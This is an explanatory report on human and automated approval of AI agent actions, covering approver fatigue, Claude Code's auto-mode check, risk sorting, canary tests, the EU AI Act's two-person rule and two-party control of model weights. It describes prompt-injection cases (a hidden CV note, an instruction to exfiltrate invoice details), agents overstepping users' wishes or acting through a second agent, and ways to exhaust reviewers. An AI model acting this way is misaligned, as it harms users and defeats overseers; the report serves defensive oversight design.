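Some people turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file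 contains.

People also miss problems when they have seen few prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly sabotaged. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output raised the share to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than other people. Each participant did only three tasks, so a long run of earlier prompts can't explain these results. Many participants were concentrating on finishing the task.

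Asking approvers how confident they are doesn't reliably show whether they have missed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with an agent whose code sometimes passed the automatic tests but broke one of the requirements. The programmers missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

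### Adding approvers who rarely refuse

If a company responded to the Anthropic result by requiring a second person to approve every command, and each person independently approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, both would approve 75% of them (0.864²). To get that share below 5%, the company would have to require approval from 21 people. At the 5% refusal rate that testers showed after 50 prompts, it would need 59 people.

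Requiring all 21 of those people to approve each command would also make the agent much less useful. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of prompts. If each of the 21 independently refused 3% of safe commands, together they would block 47% of the safe commands.

If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval provides very little evidence that a command is safe. It multiplies the odds by only 1.12, compared with 19 for an approval from someone in the earlier model who is right 95% of the time. It would take about 25 of these approvals to provide as much evidence as one from the more careful person. If an agent can ask two of the less careful people and needs only one approval, 98% of dangerous commands get through.

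### An automated check as an additional approver

An automated check can act as another approver that doesn't tire. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which a model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what was flagged. In an early evaluation, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about twice a day. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

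Because the testers and the check judged the same commands, their decisions can be combined.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The check alone let through 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. Requiring a person to approve as well would reduce that to 110, or 10.4%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed instead of 6, and the figure would have been 9.5%. The commands that got past the check were evidently harder for people to catch too. To catch those six, a person would have to read every command and would sometimes refuse a safe one.

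If a person can instead overrule the check, a command goes ahead when either the person or the check approves it, and 87% of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead. Claude Code partly works this way. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route, but it may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. People may read more carefully after a block, as they did after the alerts in Li's experiment, but three-quarters of participants there still noticed nothing. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic doesn't let the user override a block by approving the action. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For other irreversible actions, a company could send any appeal against a block to a second person who has time to investigate.

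The check also has weaknesses. In the early evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Apollo Research, an outside firm, later tested it with synthetic attacks, and improvements cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Willison thinks no version could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run an innocent-sounding setup tool that steals data. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

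Data from real use also favour the automated check, but less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the work done in each may have differed, and an AI model graded the sessions.

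### Rules that people write in advance

People could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 actions, and the other seven went further than the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

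One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
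|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model reviewed first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

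The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 they wrote to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Before the simulated day began, they had said how the assistant should handle some of these actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions for which they had answered "never".

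Yan can't say why this group approved more, because its members saw prompts only for the actions that their own rules sent back to them. The groups also weren't fully randomised, since Yan added people to the third group later, but the original random sample gave a similar result. The simulation lasted about two minutes and had no real consequences, so it is weak evidence about fatigue. But removing eight harmless prompts from the second group's day didn't make its members refuse more of the rest, which casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to better decisions.

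Choosing "ask" protects people only if they read the prompt when it appears. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping any required one, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Yan suggests that systems could turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that learns from approvals given out of fatigue could make those mistakes permanent, so users should confirm any such rule before it takes effect.

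### Better evidence or a second person

Approvers do better when they can see what an action would lead to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that may send an outside auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction in one document makes the agent copy the full invoice details into a file, and the agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

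They showed 80 volunteers requests of this kind, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

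The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be chance, but the difference between the first and last is large. Two people who each read the short description would take a combined 33 seconds or so. If both had to approve a request and their errors were independent, they would approve 30% of unsafe requests and refuse 16% of safe ones. One person with the best screen also takes 33 seconds, but approves 24% of unsafe requests and refuses 14% of safe ones. A company that has 33 seconds for each request should therefore improve the screen before it adds a second approver.

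Reviewers in a real office would probably miss more of the unsafe requests, because these would make up less than half of the requests they see. A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned view of an agent's work made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### Spending attention on fewer actions

If an AI agent produces 500 permission prompts a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, one person would spend 4.2 hours a day reading them, and two people would spend 8.3 hours in total. If the company instead sent only the ten most dangerous actions to two people, and each person spent ten minutes on each action, the reviews would take 3.3 person-hours. That is less time than one person would spend reading all 500 prompts, and each of the ten actions would get 40 times as much review time.

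Longer reviews don't guarantee better ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding and fixing a defect takes time, which may account for some of the difference.

To find the ten actions, the company has to sort all 500 by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that first applies rules forbidding some actions, then rules allowing low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For the company, the result might look like this:

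| Action | Possible harm | Can it be undone? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's invoice | Low | Nothing to undo | Allow and log |
| Edit a draft report | Low | Yes | Allow and keep the old version |
| Pay $80 to a known bank account | Low | Perhaps | Automated check |
| Pay $80,000 to a new bank account | High | Probably not | Automated check, then two people |
| Send customers' data to an unknown address | High | No | Forbid |

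The company can also move actions into a safer row. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. If "delete" moves items to a folder that the system empties after 30 days, an approver no longer has to catch a mistaken deletion beforehand.

Having people approve a plan before the work starts also saves attention. They get one request instead of 500, and the 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people read them. Many of those rejections were probably about the best way to do the job, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a later step, such as a wrong account number. The approval should therefore cover something that software can check, such as "pay these 11 invoices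 to the accounts on file". Any payment outside that list would go back to a person.

### Limits on each reviewer's load

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. With each further request, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest, that figure fell to 42%. Both figures are high because the test set consisted mostly of hard cases. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in real people.

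An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 added actions.

A company can cap the number of requests each person reviews in a day. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals had fallen to about 5% after 50 prompts, so the cap should be well below 50. But people missed 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a cap won't help much unless reviewers also get better evidence and more time for each request. At 30 requests per person, 500 prompts a day would need 17 reviewers, which is another reason to sort the requests first. Once everyone has reached the cap, the system should hold further high-risk requests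 until the next day. Otherwise, an attacker could get a dangerous request through by first sending enough others to use up the cap.

### Planted test requests

A company can measure its own approvers, much as Anthropic measured its testers, by using the test requests suggested earlier, which the system never carries out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these requests canaries and suggests that an approver who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained.

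Ten tests are enough to tell a good approver from a poor one. Someone who catches 90% of harmful requests has a 93% chance of catching at least eight of the ten, while someone who catches half has only about a 5% chance. If each person reviews ten real actions a day and the company adds one test a day, each person will have completed ten tests within two working weeks. With 500 quick prompts a day, one test would be easier to miss, but the company would learn whether anyone is reading the prompts.

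The tests may not keep people alert for long. The programmers in Dissanayake's study dealt with a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a monthly test would measure attention without improving it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for performance reviews. Approvers who fear a bad score may refuse anything unusual, so the company should count wrong refusals as well. It should also vary the tests, or approvers will learn to recognise them and keep approving everything else.

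### When a dangerous action looks safe

The main objection to sorting actions by risk is that a dangerous action can end up in the low-risk group, where nobody reads it. Yan built a classifier that used an AI model to assign tools to categories such as spending and deletion. When a rule banned a category outright, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. People may also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45.

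Sorting errors can matter more than reviewing errors. Suppose the sorting sends 90% of dangerous actions to the two reviewers, who together miss 10% of those, and the rest go ahead unchecked. Then 19% of dangerous actions get through, and even perfect reviewers could reduce that only to 10%. The 19% is still far below the 86.4% that got past Anthropic's testers. With the same reviewers, the sorting would have to find only about 16% of dangerous actions to do better than one person who reads every prompt as those testers did. It would have to find far more to do better than the automated check, which missed 11% by itself, so the company should run the check on every action and use sorting only to decide what people read.

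Judging actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps, as with the auditor's file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 69 of 80 violations of this kind, but only 16 when they removed its record of earlier steps. For payments, the running total suggested earlier for each bank account would serve as that record.

The company can also have someone review a random sample of the actions it treated as low-risk. If 490 actions a day skip human review and someone reads ten of them, the chance of reading any given misclassified action is about 2%. Over time, the sample will show how often actions are misclassified, but it won't stop an individual bad payment. If one mistake with a tool would be disastrous, it is safer not to give the agent that tool.

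## Rules and proposals that require several people to approve AI actions

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but mostly lets their developers and users decide how many people that takes. But it requires at least two people to confirm a match made by software that identifies people at a distance.

### The two-person rule in Article 14(5)

The European Commission's *Article 14* would bar a stadium from acting on a facial recognition match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule would apply, for example, if the stadium's cameras recorded someone throwing a flare and software matched the face to a name in a database of known offenders.

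The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from their faces, voices or other bodily features without their active involvement. The European Commission's examples include the stadium search, a search for a burglar filmed by a private security camera, and a broadcaster's search for public figures in its archive. The rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account, or entering a stadium through a gate where visitors step in front of a camera. It also doesn't apply to an AI agent that pays invoices or deletes files.

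Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to their systems, so overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private stadium that installs its system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never need a second reviewer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

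### What the rule leaves open

The Act doesn't define "separately". *Recital 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the lawmakers' explanation and guides interpretation but isn't binding. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries could be enough to show that the two checks took place. Neither the article nor the recital prevents the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

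The article also doesn't specify who chooses the reviewers or what happens when one of them rejects the match. It requires two confirmations but doesn't limit how many people the stadium may ask. A security manager who is sure the software is right could keep asking colleagues in the control room until two agree.

The table shows how much this matters if each reviewer correctly judges 80% of true matches and 80% of false ones, and their errors are independent.

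| Rule | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Two assigned reviewers, both of whom must confirm | 4% | 36% |
| Any two of three assigned reviewers | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any two of ten, and the manager asks all of them if necessary | 62% | Almost none |

All but the first of these arrangements appear to meet the wording of Article 14(5), but the last confirms about fifteen times as many false matches as an assigned pair. A stadium could avoid these extra errors by naming the reviewers for each match in advance and keeping every rejection in the log.

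The law firm DLA Piper suggests that high-stakes decisions may need two reviewers, escalation to senior management or a tie-breaker. With a tie-breaker, two of three people must agree, instead of both assigned reviewers. In this example, the tie-breaker would be needed for about a third of matches. The stadium would accept many correct identifications that it would otherwise reject, but also more false ones. It should keep the stricter rule that both reviewers must agree if a false match could lead to someone's arrest and a missed one would only let a fan escape a ban.

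### Whether two people match faces better than one

The 80% in the table is in the middle of the range that researchers find. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports that people's average accuracy on many tests with unfamiliar faces is between 60% and 90%. The tests usually show both photographs side by side, often with no time limit.

Combining several people's answers improves accuracy in face matching. In earlier research that Carragher and Hancock describe, groups of people who judged independently did about 20% better than the average individual. The gain was 11–26% on a harder task with faces in surgical masks. *Unfamiliar face matching* (Dowsett and Burton, 2015) reports four experiments in which pairs who worked together were more accurate than individuals. This was usually because the pair adopted its better member's answer, though on difficult tasks both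 members improved.

Carragher and Hancock report that pairs who never meet gain about as much accuracy as pairs who talk. Checking separately, as the Act requires, therefore shouldn't reduce accuracy much, and it prevents one reviewer from pressuring the other.

But the experiments combined answers differently from the Act. Carragher and Hancock had 113 people judge 80 pairs of faces on a scale from 1 ("definitely different") to 6 ("definitely same"), then averaged different people's scores. If one person answers 6 and another answers 3 (a guess that the faces differ), the average is 4.5, so the pair's answer is "same". Under Article 14(5), the stadium can't act on that answer because the second person hasn't confirmed the match. Averaging can reduce both kinds of error, whereas requiring two confirmations reduces false matches but rejects more true ones. The experiments show that a second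 person adds useful information, but they don't measure how accurate the Act's rule would be.

Carragher and Hancock also found that groups of three did better than groups of two. People are inconsistent, so combining one person's repeated answers to the same faces also helped, though less. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants judged the same 200 pairs of faces on three consecutive days. They were about 90% accurate each day but answered only 75–80% of the pairs correctly on all three. Someone who resubmits a false match to the same reviewer may therefore get a different answer without new evidence.

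### Who is competent to check a match

Even with a requirement for competence and training, neither a job title nor a course guarantees accuracy. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, passport officers and students did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, although the result varied with the kind of photograph and whether the faces matched. Carragher and Hancock report that training courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by about 6% or not at all.

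However, people differ a great deal in natural ability, so testing candidates should work better than training whoever is on duty. If each reviewer were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, and their errors were independent, an assigned pair would confirm 1% of false matches instead of 4% and reject 19% of true matches instead of 36%.

Independence is harder to achieve. Both reviewers know that the software has found a match, because they have to verify it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which invented answers from a face-recognition program influenced people's judgements even though the researchers had told them to ignore the answers. In a different study, invented answers from another person had a similar effect. If this shared influence gave the two reviewers' errors a correlation of 0.3, the assigned pair would confirm 8.8% of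 false matches, more than twice the rate in the table.

The stadium could reduce the bias by mixing the software's matches with pairs of photographs known to show different people. The reviewers then couldn't assume that every pair was a high-confidence match from the software.

### Two-person control of AI model weights

AI companies use two-person controls to protect their most valuable files, the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. No one can undo the theft, so a second approval is easier to justify than for an ordinary action.

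*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack an AI company and five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Its priorities include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. Limiting access also reduces the number of people a thief could recruit or impersonate.

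In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would give a colleague a business reason and get access for a limited time. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which access to storage containing model weights requires approval from several parties and permissions expire.

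Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It doesn't disclose how many employees can give the second authorisation, who chooses among them, or whether someone who has been refused can ask another approver. It also doesn't give the number of requests or the share refused. Some secrecy is sensible because a thief could target known approvers, but a company could publish its refusal rate, or the results of tests with false requests, without naming anyone.

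Anthropic's safety policy at the time did not require the new security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had or could request access to systems that process the weights. Two-party authorisation still makes theft by such a person harder.

In the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, one employee makes a request and a colleague approves it. If an AI agent that runs experiments makes the request instead, the company would need a second human approver to keep two people involved, as with AI-written code.

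### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

International proposals for AI agents in general concentrate on when a person should be involved. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, the last of which is human oversight.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every step an agent takes. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. They cite Singapore's governance framework, which calls for approval checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set. Where one agent delegates work to others, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep oversight of the whole chain.

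The human-oversight principle doesn't specify how many people should approve an action, who should choose them or whether they should decide independently. It describes an agent that pauses and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A company could satisfy this with one approver or five, and the principle doesn't prohibit an agent from asking again after a refusal.

Some of the products that Bengio and colleagues describe let the approver edit an action as well as approve or reject it. This is convenient with one approver, but if there are two and the second changes an invoice from $8,000 to $80,000, the first has not approved the new amount. The system should send the edited version back to the first approver, as code-review tools can do when an author changes code after approval.

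Bengio and colleagues also propose relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would save approvers time, but the evidence of reliability has to come from similar actions. A thousand correct $80 payments to known suppliers are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a request to send $80,000 to a new account. The company could drop the second approver for small payments and keep both for large ones until the agent has proved reliable with those too.

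According to data from Anthropic, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Watching and interrupting may be a good substitute for prior approval when an agent is drafting a report, but interrupting an agent can't stop a payment it has already sent.

### An Australian framework for systems of agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework written for the Australian government about agents that work together. For systems run by a single organisation, its advice on human oversight covers limits on each reviewer's load, sorting by risk, and planted tests, all discussed earlier. It also recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions, because someone who can only approve has little control over what happens next.

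This advice doesn't set a number of approvers or a rule for choosing them. If requests exceed the reviewers' capacity, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. If it adds reviewers, it should still assign each request to one person or panel, so that the agent can't try more reviewers until one approves.

Reid and colleagues do discuss independence when AI agents vote among themselves. They recommend hiding the agents' answers from one another at first, varying the order in which they contribute, and using different models, because models tend to make the same mistakes. They cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that replaces its second human approver with a second AI model may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

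They also describe how an agent without permission for an action can get it done through a second agent that has permission and treats the request as legitimate. They propose checking authority again at each sensitive step. Human approvers need the same protection, since a message saying that "finance has agreed" doesn't prove that anyone in finance has.

### Oversight built on distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from the possibility that overseers will fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux argues that the AI Act addresses competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective. Laux borrows a remedy from democratic government, which limits officials' power instead of assuming they will use it well.

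Under Laux's six principles, overseers should decide collectively, serve limited terms, justify their decisions, and have limited powers. People should be able to challenge decisions and hold overseers accountable, and the process should be transparent. For payments by an AI agent, this might mean a panel of three whose members serve for six months and record their reasons, with an outside auditor reading a sample.

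Laux's principles leave organisations to decide whether a panel of three needs two votes or three to approve an action, and whether a requester who is refused may approach another panel. The experiments on bribery and rotation described earlier suggest that collective decisions and limited terms work better together than either does alone.

| Rule or proposal | Number of approvers | Who selects them | Independence | After a refusal |
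|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two | Not specified | Separate checks, but one person may be the operator | No action without two confirmations, but asking others isn't ruled out |
| Singapore Consensus, human-oversight principle | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No rule on asking again |
| Reid and colleagues, on systems run by one organisation | Not specified | Not specified | Recommended for votes by AI agents | Reviewers can stop agents and reverse actions |
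| Laux | More than one, through collective decisions | Limited terms, but no fixed method | Distrust of overseers as a general principle | Reasons and a right of challenge, but no voting rule |

The technical draft EP-QUORUM is more exact about the number and identity of approvers, but it leaves the organisation to decide how much a refusal counts. General principles are useful because a hospital and a bank can apply them differently, but a company can also claim to follow them while using an open pool of approvers and keeping no record of refusals.

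### The case for requiring more people

Lawmakers included Article 14(5) because an incorrect match can seriously harm someone. The person the software wrongly names has no part in the decision and may not know it is happening. A second reviewer is one of the few protections that person has before the police or a security guard arrives.

A second person also protects against abuse. An operator who wants to use a stadium's cameras to trace a former partner would have to persuade a colleague to confirm the match. The protection would be stronger if the operator who started the search could not count as one of the two reviewers, because they would then have to persuade two colleagues. A company may likewise trust the judgement of an executive who wants a copy of a model's weights and still not want anyone to be able to take the weights alone.

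This argument holds even if the second approver is no more accurate than the first. Even a mediocre reviewer can refuse to take part in something obviously improper, and anyone planning it risks being reported.

### The case against

The most straightforward objection is delay, and the lawmakers addressed it by adding that the two checks should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays". If each reviewer answers within five minutes 80% of the time, independently of the other, both do so only 64% of the time. When a child is missing on a railway platform, waiting for the second answer could do more harm than having a guard approach the wrong person. Asking three reviewers at once would produce at least two answers within five minutes 90% of the time, but the reviewers might disagree.

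Responsibility can also become less clear, because after a wrongful ejection from the stadium, each reviewer can point out that the other agreed. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, rather than searching afterwards for the one person who caused a failure. The stadium could make one reviewer answerable for comparing the faces and the other for confirming the person's identity from separate evidence, such as a ticket record. The two reviewers would then also be less likely to make the same mistake.

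The remaining objection is that a second approval can become a formality, and a regulator may find it hard to tell when it has. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing, which can check documentation or cybersecurity against fixed standards, can't easily establish whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that a log contains two names for each match, but the log would be the same if both people had clicked "confirm" without looking.

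Face matching is unusually well suited to answering this objection, because an inspector can test a pair with photographs of people whose identities are known. In a test with 50 false matches, the assigned pair in the earlier example would confirm about two if their errors were independent, while a pair that confirmed everything would confirm all 50. The log alone would not show an inspector this difference.
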